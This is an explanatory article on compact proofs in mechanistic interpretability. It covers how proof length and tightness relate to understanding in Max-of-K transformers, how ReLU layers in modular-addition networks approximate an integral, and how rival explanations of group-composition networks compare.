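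The correlation also rests on only three clusters of proofs, because all 100 sub-cubic strategies sit close together, at around 2^21 or 2^22 operations and 2^12 or 2^13 unexplained dimensions. It disappears within the sub-cubic cluster, where the low-rank QK proof has fewer unexplained dimensions than the basic sub-cubic proof but takes more operations. The 100 strategies come from combining a few options in every possible way. Gross and colleagues added one of these options, for the direct path, purely for comparison, and it never gives a tighter bound than its alternative.

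The clusters come from the way Gross worked. He told Filan that he first chose a proof length, such as one cubic or quadratic in the vocabulary size, then looked at each part of the network and asked how much of its variation he could capture within that limit. The experiment therefore measured how much of the accuracy a knowledgeable person could still prove at lengths chosen in advance, not what lengths result when people understand a network to varying degrees.

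The savings are also very uneven. The one insight behind the cubic proof cuts the number of operations by a factor of about four million. The next insight, described in Topos Institute's slides as attention mattering more than copying, cuts it by a factor of about 16. The nearly rank-one structure of EQKE, which comes closest to explaining how the network finds the maximum, gives no visible saving at this size. Gross told Filan that it takes "surprisingly little detail" to avoid exponential growth. The number of operations saved is therefore a poor guide to how much someone has learned about the network.

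Growth rates are a somewhat better measure. In ten-number networks, doubling the vocabulary from 64 to 128 raises the cubic proof from 2^28 operations to 2^31, the eightfold increase expected from v³ growth. The sub-cubic proof goes only from 2^23 to 2^24, so its advantage grows from 32-fold to 128-fold. Gross proposed to Filan that the exponents in a proof's growth rate could measure an explanation's depth. Ideally, a proof would go over the weights once and the data once, so its length would scale with the sum of their sizes, whereas running the network on every data point scales with their product.

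Gross also made the stronger claim in the interview that reasonably short proofs can't be found without understanding. These experiments can't establish that, because people who already understood the networks designed all the strategies, and nobody searched for a short, tight proof that doesn't rely on such knowledge. The paper claims only that shorter proofs "seem to require and provide more mechanistic understanding".

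### Faithfulness and tightness

Gross and colleagues also tested whether a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound when proof length stays the same. Several of the sub-cubic proofs treat EQKE as a rank-one matrix, which is a better approximation for some of the 151 networks than for others. The ratio of the matrix's largest singular value to its second largest measures how good the approximation is, and it averages about 620 with a standard deviation of 130. Using the same proof strategy for every network keeps the length nearly constant, so differences in the bound must come from the networks.

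The trend is clearest for a strategy called "svd". Its best-fitting line is

bound tightness = 0.00020 × ratio + 0.44,

with an R² of 0.41, which means that the ratio accounts for 41% of the variation in tightness. Moving from a ratio of 490 to one of 750, from one standard deviation below the average to one above, raises the predicted tightness from about 0.54 to 0.59. In networks with other input lengths and vocabularies, R² for the same strategy ranges from 0.22 to 0.42.

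The effect is modest, and 0.41 comes from the strategy with the clearest trend. The correlation is also partly a consequence of how the proof works. The "svd" strategy allows for an error of √2 times the largest singular value of whatever the rank-one piece leaves out. That singular value is roughly the second singular value of EQKE, and a larger second singular value both lowers the ratio and loosens the bound. If a proof's tightness is to measure faithfulness, its bound should loosen when the explanation omits more, but the built-in link means the correlation doesn't add much independent evidence.

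Comparing strategies of about the same length shows larger effects. The mean+diff trick raises the accuracy guaranteed by the basic sub-cubic proof from 34.9% to 70.2%. The low-rank QK proof guarantees 28.4% in a version that relies on SVD alone and 67.5% in the better version. For the low-rank direct path, the SVD-only version guarantees 0.0003%, or about 57 of 16,777,216 inputs, while the better version guarantees 63.3%.

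### Why more understanding went with looser bounds

Across the whole table, however, proofs that use more understanding give weaker guarantees. The guarantee falls from 99.92% for brute force, which uses no understanding, to 95.31% for the cubic proof and about 30% for the quadratic proofs, which use the most. In their conference slides, Gross and colleagues ask why more structure doesn't always give a better bound.

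They describe it as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group reverses in the pooled data. For example, a hospital can have better survival rates than its rival for both mild and severe cases but a worse overall rate because it takes more severe cases. Here the groups are classes of proof. Within a class, networks that fit the explanation better get tighter bounds. Across classes, the proofs that use more understanding also attempt the greatest compression, and they lose accuracy because the explanation leaves out small effects in the network.

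Gross and colleagues interpret the losses in two ways. The losses may be unavoidable, because unless a network is exactly compressible, compressing it further will always discard something, however good the explanation. Or loose bounds may reveal gaps in current understanding, in which case they should tighten as interpretability improves. Both could be true, and the bounds alone don't show how much of a loss comes from each cause. A proof that guarantees 70% may come from an explanation that is missing something important, or from one that is as good as any explanation of that size can be.

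Proof length therefore means little unless the guarantee is held fixed, because anyone can shorten a proof by proving less. If length were the only criterion, a trivial proof would count as showing the most understanding. The useful comparison is between the shortest proofs that reach the same guarantee. In the table, a guarantee of 60% takes about 2^21 operations on an average network, 95% takes 2^25, and 99% takes the full 2^47.

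By that standard, the quadratic proofs fail at this size. They take about as many operations as the basic sub-cubic proof and guarantee less than half as much. A researcher who judged explanations only by length and tightness would reject the one that makes the most use of the network's structure in favor of a cruder one. The next section explains why the quadratic proofs' bounds are so loose.

### Longer inputs

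None of these proofs is necessary for inputs of four numbers, because running the network on every input takes a minute or a minute and a half, as Gross told Filan. Short proofs become useful when brute force is impossible, so Gross and colleagues trained another 604 networks, some with a larger vocabulary, on longer inputs and reused the same proof strategies.

| Numbers per input | Vocabulary | Brute-force operations | Cubic operations | Cubic guarantee | Sub-cubic operations | Sub-cubic guarantee |
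|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 2^47 | 2^25 | 95.3% | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| 5 | 64 | 2^54 | 2^26 | 94.1% | 2^22 | 70.5% |
| 10 | 64 | 2^86 | 2^28 | 91.4% | 2^23 | 67.4% |
| 10 | 128 | 2^96 | 2^31 | 88.2% | 2^24 | 62.2% |
| 20 | 64 | 2^148 | 2^29 | 88.4% | 2^24 | 56.1% |

For twenty numbers there are 2^120 possible inputs, too many for any computer to check one by one, yet the cubic proof takes under two minutes and guarantees at least 88.4% accuracy. As the input grows from four numbers to twenty, the brute-force proof's unexplained dimensions rise from 2^30 to 2^126, while the cubic proof's stay at about 2^14 because only the two small position tables get bigger.

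The bounds do get looser as the list gets longer. The networks' true accuracy (estimated from samples for the longer inputs) is still about 99.5% with twenty numbers, but the cubic proof's bound is about 11 percentage points lower, compared with fewer than 5 for four numbers. One likely reason is that the largest and second-largest numbers tend to be closer together in a longer list. For random numbers from 0 to 63, the average distance between them is roughly 13 in a list of four and 3 in a list of twenty. The networks studied earlier need a distance of about three before the other tokens stop mattering, so a proof that makes worst-case assumptions about those tokens will fail more often. This would hurt the sub-cubic proof more, because it doesn't certify inputs in which another number is close to the largest, and its bound does fall further.

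These networks test the approach only on longer inputs. They all have a single attention head and do the same task, so the argument written for four numbers carries over. They don't show whether the approach can handle a more complicated algorithm.

### What the proofs taught about the networks

If short proofs contain understanding, we should be able to extract some of it from them. Gross and colleagues give a few examples. Replacing every row of EU, the direct path's table, with the average row has little effect on the guarantee, so the direct path must depend very little on the query token. We can also run all the strategies on a network and see which gives the tightest bound. If a strategy for the direct path gives a tighter bound when it first subtracts an average over query tokens, the token vectors share a strong component that the final matrix U doesn't filter out.

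The parts of a proof that are hard to shorten can also show where understanding is incomplete. Every sub-cubic proof still multiplies out EVOU, the copying table, and the researchers don't fully understand copying.

The match is less conclusive than it seems, however. Gross and colleagues also write that handling EVOU seems to require a more sophisticated algorithm for checking convex hulls, which is a problem of proof technique. Proof length alone doesn't show whether a proof stays long because nobody understands that part of the network, because nobody has found the right inequality, or because no shorter proof exists.

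The copying table's v²d term also hides progress on the other parts of the network. Because d is smaller than v, this term is larger than the vd² or vd terms that the low-rank and quadratic proofs achieve for those parts. All the sub-cubic proofs therefore have the same overall growth rate, however well they deal with attention and the direct path. The growth rates in the first table list a term for each part because the improvement is visible only when each part is scored separately.

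Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs "did not lead to qualitatively novel insights". They had already worked out the algorithm when they designed the proofs, and the proofs mostly added quantitative detail, such as how little the direct path depends on the query token.

Automating the search for proofs wouldn't necessarily change this, according to a footnote in the paper. Each proof can reach its target length without using the fact that attention rises steadily with token size, so the researchers don't expect an automated search for compact proofs to discover that pattern.

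## The Max-of-K transformer: why small unexplained errors weaken short proofs

The low-rank QK proof guarantees 67.5% accuracy on average and the quadratic QK proof only 31.6%, yet both explain attention the same way: EQKE, the table of attention scores, is nearly a rank-one matrix. The proofs differ only in how they bound the small part of EQKE that this explanation leaves out, so the difference of 36 percentage points doesn't reflect a worse understanding of how the network finds the maximum.

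### Four matrices and what they leave over

EQKE is the product of four smaller matrices: one for the query tokens, W_Q, W_K, and one for the tokens receiving attention. To avoid multiplying them out in full, C splits each one into rank-one pieces and a leftover. Gross and colleagues take two such pieces out of each token matrix and one out of each of W_Q and W_K. Counting the leftovers, the token matrices have three parts each and the other two have two, so the product expands into 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 terms. In 35 of these, at least one factor is rank one, so the whole term is rank one and takes little compute to calculate exactly. The 36th term is the product of the four leftovers.

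C needs a limit on how much this last term can change the difference between two scores in the same row, because only differences affect attention. In the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, the true maximum is just under 1.85. Before the network divides by √32, a token's score rises by about 7 for each increase of 1 in the token's value, so the error is at most about a quarter of that rise. But finding this maximum requires multiplying out the leftovers, and the methods that take less computation give much higher limits.

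| How to limit the leftover term | Growth in operations | Largest possible difference | In steps of token size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply out all four leftovers and measure | v²d | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply some together, then use the max row-diff trick | vd² | 7.94 | 1.1 |
| Find the largest singular value of the product | vd² | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Multiply the four largest singular values | vd² | 43 | 6 |
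| Use the max row-diff trick along the whole chain | vd | 97.06 | 14 |
| Multiply the overall sizes of the four | vd | 2,732 | 390 |

A matrix's largest singular value is the size of its largest rank-one piece, and also the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. For the four leftovers these values are about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4, so together they can't stretch a vector more than about 30-fold. They would reach that limit only if each matrix turned the vector it stretches most into exactly the one that the next matrix stretches most. In this network they don't line up that way, and the largest singular value of the product is only 7.6. (The table multiplies both figures by √2, because comparing two entries of a row amounts to multiplying by a vector of length √2.)

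The low-rank proof can use the second row of the table, and removing two pieces from every factor lowers its limit further, to 5.67. The quadratic proof has to use the fifth row. With a limit of 97, it cannot rule out that a token 14 below the maximum gets as much attention as the maximum.

A rough calculation shows how much this weakens the guarantee. Other tokens stop mattering in this network when they are about three below the maximum. Allowing one extra step for the error raises that distance to 4, and allowing 14 extra steps raises it to 17. Among random inputs of four numbers, the largest is at least 4 above all the others about 80% of the time, but at least 17 above them only about 30% of the time. The actual guarantees are close to these estimates, at 78.4% with partial multiplication and 29.3% with the chained trick, though the second figure also includes a loss from handling the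 direct path with less computation.

### Worst-case and typical totals

Suppose a calculation contains 10,000 small errors, each either +e or −e. If they all have the same sign, they add up to 10,000e in size. If the signs are independent and equally likely to be plus or minus, the total is typically about 100e in size. This is because the square of the total includes each error times itself, which contributes e² per error, or 10,000e² altogether. It also includes the products of different errors, which are +e² as often as −e² and so cancel on average. The squared total therefore averages 10,000e², whose square root is 100e.

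The same thing happens inside EQKE. Each entry of the leftover term is a sum of 32 × 32 × 32 = 32,768 products of four small weights. If the products all have the same sign, their sum is about 181 times (the square root of 32,768) as large as it would be with random signs.

The last row of the table shows the effect of this factor. It measures the overall size of a matrix by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The sizes of the four leftovers multiply to 1,932, and the size of their product can't be larger than that. If the leftovers were random and unrelated, the expected size would be about 1,932 / 181, or 10.7. The actual size is about 12. So the same four sizes, which take little computation, give either an estimate about 11% too low or a guaranteed upper bound 160 times too high.

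Each 32-by-32 matrix added to the chain multiplies the gap by √32, or about 5.7, so ten more would multiply it by about 34 million. Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short, human-interpretable explanation of why noise doesn't build up across a network's layers. If so, deeper networks will give looser bounds even when researchers understand their main algorithm well.

### Why the absence of a pattern is hard to prove

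A proof could use the lower figure if it established that the errors don't line up, but examining each matrix separately isn't enough. For example, a list of 10,000 random signs and a copy of it each pass any test of randomness. But if we multiply them entry by entry, every product is +1 and the total is 10,000, instead of about 100, the typical size for independent lists. The obvious way to rule out such a relation between matrices is to multiply them, which is the work the short proof was supposed to avoid.

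The digits of pi pose a similar problem. Samora (2026), in *The Afterlife of Pi*, tells how Augustus De Morgan noticed a shortage of 7s in the 607 decimal places that William Shanks had calculated by hand. There were 44, when an even share would be about 61. The shortage could reflect a property of pi, but chance is a reasonable explanation, since counts in 607 random digits have a standard deviation of about 7 and any of the ten digits could come up short. Counting digits can't prove, however, that each one makes up a tenth of pi's digits in the long run.

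The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded Gross and colleagues' project, makes the same comparison in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. It lists the randomness of pi's digits and the behaviour of certain cryptographic hash functions, which scramble data by a fixed recipe, as phenomena that seem to come from a lack of structure but whose proof people consider out of reach. Both still have short descriptions. A short program can print as many digits of pi as anyone wants, for example, but it is hard to prove that no digit appears more often than the others in the long run. A network's weights also aren't literally random, because a training procedure produces them, so a proof would have to show that training didn't arrange them harmfully.

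The comparison with pi is limited, because pi has infinitely many digits and the leftovers in this network have only 6,144 entries. A computer can multiply them out almost instantly. There is a proof that the errors stay small, and it isn't long. But nobody has found a proof that grows more slowly than the multiplication. Such a proof would matter for much larger networks.

### How random the leftovers are

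Gross and colleagues call the leftovers "structureless" because they found no pattern in them. The entries of each of the four matrices follow an approximately normal distribution, and no further component stands out in the SVD. As a more direct test, they replaced the entries with random values 100 times and measured the largest difference within a row of the product. This averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13, when they shuffled the existing entries, and the result was nearly the same when they drew new values from a normal distribution.

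The real figure of 1.85 is therefore about four standard deviations higher than random noise would give. Shuffling changes only the positions of the numbers, so the excess must come from some structure in how the leftovers are arranged, and this structure makes the errors worse. One of the researchers repeated this finding in an online reply to a reader who had asked about replacing the supposed noise with actual noise.

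Gross and colleagues noticed that the errors are larger when the query token and the attended token are both large. They guess that this comes from the training data. When the maximum of a random input is large, the next largest number tends to be further below it, so an error in the attention scores does less harm. Training would then have done less to reduce errors there.

It is still fair to call the leftovers "structureless" for some purposes. Treating them as random underestimates the error by a factor of about 1.4, whereas the quadratic proof's limit on the error is too large by a factor of more than 50. But underestimating the error is unsafe, and examining the four matrices one at a time would not have revealed the underestimate.

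### Estimating the errors

Wu's heuristic estimator for a ten-input version of the network approximates such quantities instead of bounding them. It makes a separate estimate for each possible maximum, from 1 to 64, and averages the 64 estimates, weighting each by how often that maximum occurs. For any quantity in the calculation that varies from input to input, the estimator stores ten averages, one for each tenth of the quantity's values, from lowest to highest.

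For a given maximum, the estimator first computes the distribution of attention scores for the maximum and for a randomly chosen other token. This step is exact except for rounding to tenths. The estimator then applies softmax, assuming that the scores of the nine other tokens are independent. It combines the resulting attention shares with the tables for copying and the direct path to estimate each logit, again assuming that the contributions are independent. Finally, it converts the logits into the probability of the right answer.

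Some of these assumptions are false. The estimator treats the attention a token gets as independent of what copying it adds to the logits, although the token's identity determines both. Its estimate for the well-trained network is still within 0.002 percentage points of the measured value and takes about three seconds to compute. For ten-number inputs, the cubic proof guarantees only 91.4%. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because Wu scores the average probability of the right answer and uses only inputs whose ten numbers are all different, but the gap between them is large enough that this hardly matters.

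Some of the excess in Wu's estimates for the noise-damaged networks may come from rounding, because storing more than ten numbers per quantity consistently lowers the estimates. A user who didn't know the true accuracy couldn't tell from the estimate how far off it was, or in which direction. If someone had arranged a network's leftovers to line up for one query token, a worst-case bound would still hold, but an estimate based on the leftovers' sizes would not account for the alignment.

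Wu's result also doesn't show that estimates can replace the quadratic proof. The estimator multiplies out the tables in full, which takes cubic time, so the product of four leftovers never arises. ARC describes it as very roughly mirroring the cubic proof. The random replacements are the evidence that typical-case reasoning would work for the leftovers themselves.

### Missing understanding or too strict a standard

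Gross and colleagues connect the loose bound to a gap in their understanding. They write that they don't understand how the matrices combine in a way that keeps errors from compounding, except by multiplying the matrices out. On this view, the explanation deserves its low score under the quadratic proof, because it accounts for the large rank-one piece of EQKE but not for why the rest stays small. Someone who found a quickly checkable reason for that could write a proof that was both short and tight.

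ARC concludes instead that proof is "too strict" a standard for large networks. A proof has to account for every possible interaction between parts of a network, even those irrelevant to the behaviour being explained. ARC gives an example from image recognition, where researchers found a neuron that detects curves and traced its connections to an earlier curve detector. To prove anything about the later neuron, they would have to show that no other neuron cancels the earlier one's signal. In practice they assume none does unless somebody finds one. ARC wants to make this kind of reasoning precise through heuristic explanations, which start from the default that there is no further structure and are revised when someone points some out. In *AlgZoo*, a later set of small networks, ARC uses estimates of this kind to explain why a network performs well.

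The two positions overlap. Gross and colleagues suggest moving from worst-case bounds to typical-case estimates, and have also proposed fine-tuning a network to match its explanation, which would leave less noise to bound. They differ from ARC mainly on whether there is an undiscovered short explanation for why the errors are small.

For the Max-of-K network, ARC's reading seems better. The errors stay small for much the same reason that 10,000 random +1s and −1s don't add up to 10,000, and learning more about how the network finds the maximum wouldn't change that. But this may not hold for other networks. In very preliminary experiments on networks that do modular addition, some of the same researchers found that replacing the supposed noise with random values loosened the bounds about as steeply as worst-case assumptions did. Much of that supposed noise was apparently part of the algorithm.

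## Modular addition: shortening the account of a nonlinear layer

The Max-of-K proofs could multiply most of the matrices together in advance because those networks have no ReLU layer. A ReLU layer between two matrices prevents this, since it sets different values to zero on different inputs. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, tried to shorten the account of such a layer. All four had worked on the Max-of-K proofs. They studied networks trained on modular addition, which many researchers thought they already understood.

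The network adds two numbers from 0 to 58 modulo 59, meaning it outputs the remainder after dividing their sum by 59. For example, 50 + 20 = 70, so the answer is 11. The network is a one-layer transformer whose attention always weights the two numbers equally, followed by a ReLU layer of 512 neurons. Each neuron computes one value and has its own input and output weights. The network was trained on 80% of the 59² = 3,481 possible pairs and gets all 3,481 right.

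### Clocks and pizzas

The network places each number on a circle. At frequency 1, the 59 numbers go around once in order, like the hours on a clock. At frequency 12, each step of 1 moves the point 12/59 of a full turn, or about 73°. If k is the size of this step, the number a sits at angle ka. After 59 steps the point is always back at the start, so adding angles is the same as adding modulo 59.

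In the "clock" account, which *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) credits to Nanda and colleagues, the network multiplies the coordinates of the two points to get a point at angle k(a+b). It then gives each answer c a logit proportional to cos(k(a+b−c)), which is highest when c is the right answer. With only one frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. At frequency 12, an answer that is 5 too high scores 99.4% as much. The network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely uses frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. If these have equal weight, the right answer scores 4 and no wrong answer scores more than about 1.9.

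*The Clock and the Pizza* describes a different algorithm, the "pizza", in networks with constant attention. Attention averages the two points, which gives the midpoint of the line between them. The midpoint lies in the direction k(a+b)/2 or directly opposite it. The ReLU layer then doubles the angle, and since opposite directions are half a turn apart, doubling makes them the same. The resulting logit is

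|cos(k(a−b)/2)| · cos(k(a+b−c)).

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. When the two points are nearly opposite each other, this distance is close to zero and the network gives all the answers nearly the same score.

It isn't obvious how a ReLU layer could double an angle. The evidence that it did came from running the layer on every input and examining the outputs. As a proof, that takes about 3,481 × 512 × 128 = 228 million multiplications, where 128 is the length of the vectors entering the layer. Knowing about circles and midpoints doesn't reduce this number. The accepted account described the layer's inputs and outputs, and Yip and colleagues concluded that the layer itself was still a black box.

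### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

To analyze the layer, they looked at how each neuron's weights vary. The value entering a neuron follows a cosine wave as the input number changes, and the neuron's output weights follow a cosine wave across the 59 answers. For most neurons, a single frequency accounts for over 96% of the variation on the input side and over 98% on the output side. The main frequency is almost always the same on both sides, so the neurons fall into four groups, one for each frequency.

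A wave also has a phase, the angle by which it is shifted. In each group, the output phase is almost exactly twice the input phase, with an R² above 0.99 at frequency 12. The phases are also spread fairly evenly around the circle. Leaving aside the distance factor, a neuron with input phase φ therefore adds to the logit for c an amount proportional to

ReLU[cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ).

The first part is how strongly the neuron fires, and it peaks when φ = −k(a+b)/2. For a neuron with that phase, the second part becomes cos(kc − k(a+b)), which is highest at the right answer. So the neuron that fires most strongly also favours the right answer, and this works only because the output phase is double the input phase. Neurons with slightly different phases favour answers to one side or the other, and these errors cancel. (If the midpoint is on the opposite side of the circle, the opposite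 neurons fire and the total is the same.)

With a neuron at every possible phase, the sum becomes an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(k(a+b−c)),

where φ runs from −π to π. In other words, adding up the contributions from neurons all the way around the circle gives a score that peaks at the right answer.

To check this, let θ = φ + k(a+b)/2 and D = k(a+b−c). The integrand becomes ReLU[cos θ] · cos(2θ − D), and ReLU makes it zero outside the range from −π/2 to π/2. Expanding the second cosine gives a term in cos D and a term in sin D. The sin D term cancels between positive and negative θ. The cos D term is cos D times the integral of cos θ · cos 2θ over this range, which equals 2/3.

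The real network has only about 116 neurons at frequency 12. Each one acts as a rectangle in the usual classroom method for estimating the area under a curve. The neuron's phase determines the point on the curve that gives the rectangle its height, and the size of the neuron's weights determines the width. *ReLU MLPs Can Compute Numerical Integration* (Yip, Agrawal and Gross, 2024), an earlier version of the work, contrasts this with the common picture of a neuron as an on-off switch that detects a feature. Here many neurons together compute a continuous quantity, and none of them detects the answer.

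### A bound that takes one pass through the neurons

If the layer approximates an integral, a proof can bound the error of the approximation without running the layer. Yip and colleagues first split ReLU into two halves, ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2. The x/2 half integrates to zero, and because it is linear, a program can handle it by adding a table entry for a to one for b. That leaves the curve

h(φ) = |cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)| · cos(kc + 2φ).

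The slope of this curve is never steeper than 2 for any a, b and c. At a distance x from a neuron's phase, the curve is therefore within 2x of the rectangle's height. If the rectangle extends l to the left of the phase and r to the right, its error is at most l² + r². The program adds up these bounds over all the neurons in a group. Because a neuron's output phase is only approximately twice its input phase, the program also adds each rectangle's width times the difference between the output phase and twice the input phase.

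None of these quantities depends on a, b or c, so one pass through the neurons covers every pair of inputs and every answer. One pass through 59 values then gives the average size of the integral for comparison. The time is proportional to 512 + 59, the number of neurons plus the number of possible outputs, rather than to the number of input pairs times the number of neurons. This assumes that the phases and widths are already known. A complete proof would also have to check them against the weights, which Yip and colleagues expect to be fairly straightforward but leave for later.

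The errors below are fractions of the integral's average size.

| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual error, from brute force | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Proved bound | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

Assuming that this part of the layer outputs zero would give a relative error of 1. A bound below 1 therefore shows that the integral describes some of what the layer does, and Yip and colleagues call such a bound non-vacuous.

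The bound doesn't guarantee that the network gets any sum right. A guarantee would require the right answer to outscore every other answer even after allowing for the errors. In the equal-weight example, the right answer scores 4 and the best wrong answer about 1.9. Under the proved bounds, each score could be off by up to about 1.4, enough to reverse the order even when the two input numbers are equal and the midpoint is as far from the centre as it can be. With the actual errors, each score would be off by only about 0.1. The bound also leaves out the linear half of ReLU, the layer's biases and the paths that bypass the layer.

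### Why the bound is so much larger than the error

Most of the bound comes from the neurons' uneven spacing. At frequency 12, the spacing contributes about 0.54 of the 0.70, and the inexact doubling contributes the rest. If the 116 neurons were perfectly evenly spaced and doubled their phases exactly, the same formula would give about 0.10.

Yet the actual error is 0.05 even with the uneven spacing. Yip and colleagues attribute the gap to an incomplete understanding of the integration. Errors from regions with too many rectangles partly cancel errors from neighboring regions with too few, but the researchers didn't know how to calculate this with little computation. Their bound adds up the worst-case error for each rectangle, much as the short Max-of-K proofs did for leftover noise. Here, though, the missing piece could be an explanation of how the network arranges its rectangles, which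 is more specific than an explanation of why random-looking errors stay small.

The account also fits some networks better than others. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks with different random seeds. In 100 of them, each neuron has the same main frequency on its input and output sides, and they calculated bounds only for these. The output phase closely follows twice the input phase at every main frequency in 78 of the 100, and 54 pass a rough test of even spacing.

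The 100 networks contain 358 groups of neurons, each with its own frequency. In 295 of these groups, brute-force computation showed that the integral was a good approximation, with errors below 0.1. For these groups, the median proved bound on the integration error is 0.40, or 47% of the 0.85 obtained by assuming zero output. The result is reasonably consistent among networks that fit the account, but a third of the networks did not reach this stage.

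### Secondary frequencies

The integral explains how the layer carries out the pizza algorithm, but the pizza formula is not the best fit to the network's logits. Its R² is 0.86, compared with 0.98 for the clock formula, which has no distance factor. When Yip and colleagues kept only the contribution from the |x| half of ReLU, the pizza formula fit better, with an R² of 0.99 compared with 0.85 for the clock formula.

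They traced the difference to the small part of each neuron's input that isn't at its main frequency. The next-largest wave almost always has twice the main frequency. A neuron at frequency 12 has a small wave at 24, and one at 22 has a small wave at 15, which is equivalent to 44 on a circle of 59. This secondary wave has about twice the phase of the main one, plus half a turn. Taken alone, it adds to the logits an amount proportional to

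−cos(k(a−b)) · cos(k(a+b−c)).

When the two input points are opposite each other, the main wave vanishes and the pizza algorithm can't separate the answers. But then cos(k(a−b)) is −1, so the secondary wave raises the score of the right answer. About 84% of neurons across the 151 networks have a secondary wave at double the main frequency.

Yip and colleagues found this correction by fitting formulas to the logits, not through the proof. Their bound treats each neuron as if it had only its main frequency. An explanation can evidently support a short, non-vacuous bound while leaving out a mechanism that improves the network's answers.

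Secondary waves may matter less in wider layers, because McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) found in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that they become rarer as layers widen. In larger models, one neuron may also respond to several unrelated features, which causes error in a compact proof. *Interactions between crosscoder features* defines a measure of this error.

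### Other networks that add

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the doubled phase again in networks that add modulo 23. For a simpler layer that squares its inputs instead of applying ReLU, they proved that training pulls the output phase towards twice the input phase, which gives a reason for the doubling. They also replaced the ReLU in a trained network with other functions. The network still got every answer right with |x| or x², but accuracy fell to about 4%, or chance level, with x or x³. This fits the split of ReLU into x/2 and |x|/2, with the second part being the essential one.

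Their formula for the squaring layer also suggests a way to tighten the bound. Each neuron's contribution contains the wanted signal and two unwanted terms, which depend on 2φ and 4φ. The unwanted terms cancel if the sines and cosines of these angles average to zero over the group, even when the neurons aren't evenly spaced, and a program can check the averages in one pass. |x| produces infinitely many unwanted terms, but they get steadily smaller. Checking the first few averages and bounding the rest might give a much tighter bound for ReLU with little extra computation.

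*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves a related result for ReLU layers that give the two inputs separate random phases and set each output phase to the sum of the two input phases. As the number of neurons grows, the probability of a correct answer tends to 1. The result concerns an idealised layer, so it doesn't bound the error of any particular trained network.

The cosine waves are less universal than the phase rule. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained ReLU networks with separate input weights for the two numbers, and these weights switch almost abruptly between a high and a low value. The output phase still equals the sum of the two input phases, but a proof for these networks would need a different integral, and the limit of 2 on the slope wouldn't hold for a curve with jumps. In *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron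 Modular Addition*, Memana (2026) shows that a network with one ReLU neuron need not settle on a single frequency.

Swaroop also trained networks with 30% of the training labels wrong, and these got only 0.40% of new sums right. Replacing their weights with ideal waves of the same frequencies and phases raised accuracy on new sums to 95.8%. The waves describe an algorithm partly present in the weights, but not what those networks output. An idealised network's accuracy is therefore not a substitute for a bound on how far the real network departs from it.

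The distinction between clocks and pizzas is disputed. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of networks, some with constant attention and some with learned attention. They found that both kinds formed nearly the same disc of midpoints in the first layer, and concluded that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice". If they are right, the integral may also explain networks that others had classified as clocks, though the paper does not calculate bounds for those networks.

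## Group composition: using proofs to compare rival explanations

Networks that learn group composition, a harder kind of arithmetic, also have rival explanations, and researchers have used proofs to judge them. *Evaluating Explanations* describes compact proofs as a way to score a mechanistic explanation, whichever method produced it. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks that two earlier teams had explained differently. They proposed a third explanation and tried to turn explanations into guarantees.

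The arithmetic is the composition of permutations. A permutation of five objects is a rule for rearranging them, and there are 120 such rules. Carrying out one rule and then another has the same effect as a single rule among the 120. A set with an operation like this is called a group if the operation is associative, one element changes nothing, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. Addition modulo 59 also forms a group, but changing the order can change the result when composing permutations, unlike when adding numbers. Let x swap the objects in places 1 and 2, and let y swap those in places 2 and 3. Doing y and then x moves the object in place 1 to place 2, while doing x and then y moves it to place 3. Below, x⋆y means y followed by x.

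The networks take x and y and output x⋆y. They have one layer of 128 ReLU neurons and no attention. After the input matrices are multiplied together, three lists of 120 numbers describe each neuron. The neuron adds its left weight for x to its right weight for y, applies ReLU, and multiplies the result by an output weight for each possible answer. Wu and colleagues trained on a sample 40% the size of the full set of 14,400 input pairs.

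### Matrices or cosets

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) argued that these networks multiply matrices. A representation, written ρ, assigns a matrix to every permutation so that composing two permutations corresponds to multiplying their matrices. An irreducible representation can't be split into smaller ones. The group of permutations of five objects has seven irreducible representations. For example, the sign representation assigns +1 to a permutation that takes an even number of swaps and −1 to one that takes an odd number, while the standard representation uses 4-by-4 matrices.

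According to the matrix account, the network looks up ρ(x) and ρ(y), multiplies them in the ReLU layer to get ρ(x⋆y), and multiplies the result by ρ(z⁻¹) for each possible answer z. The score for z is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of this product. In the standard representation, the trace is 4 for the right answer and at most 2 for any other.

In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, traces from the sign and standard representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the logits. Removing the part of the neurons' output that matched ρ(x⋆y) for the standard representation raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, compared with 4.79 for random guessing. The loss is higher when the network gives less probability to right answers. This evidence is substantial, but the account doesn't specify how a layer of ReLU neurons multiplies two matrices.

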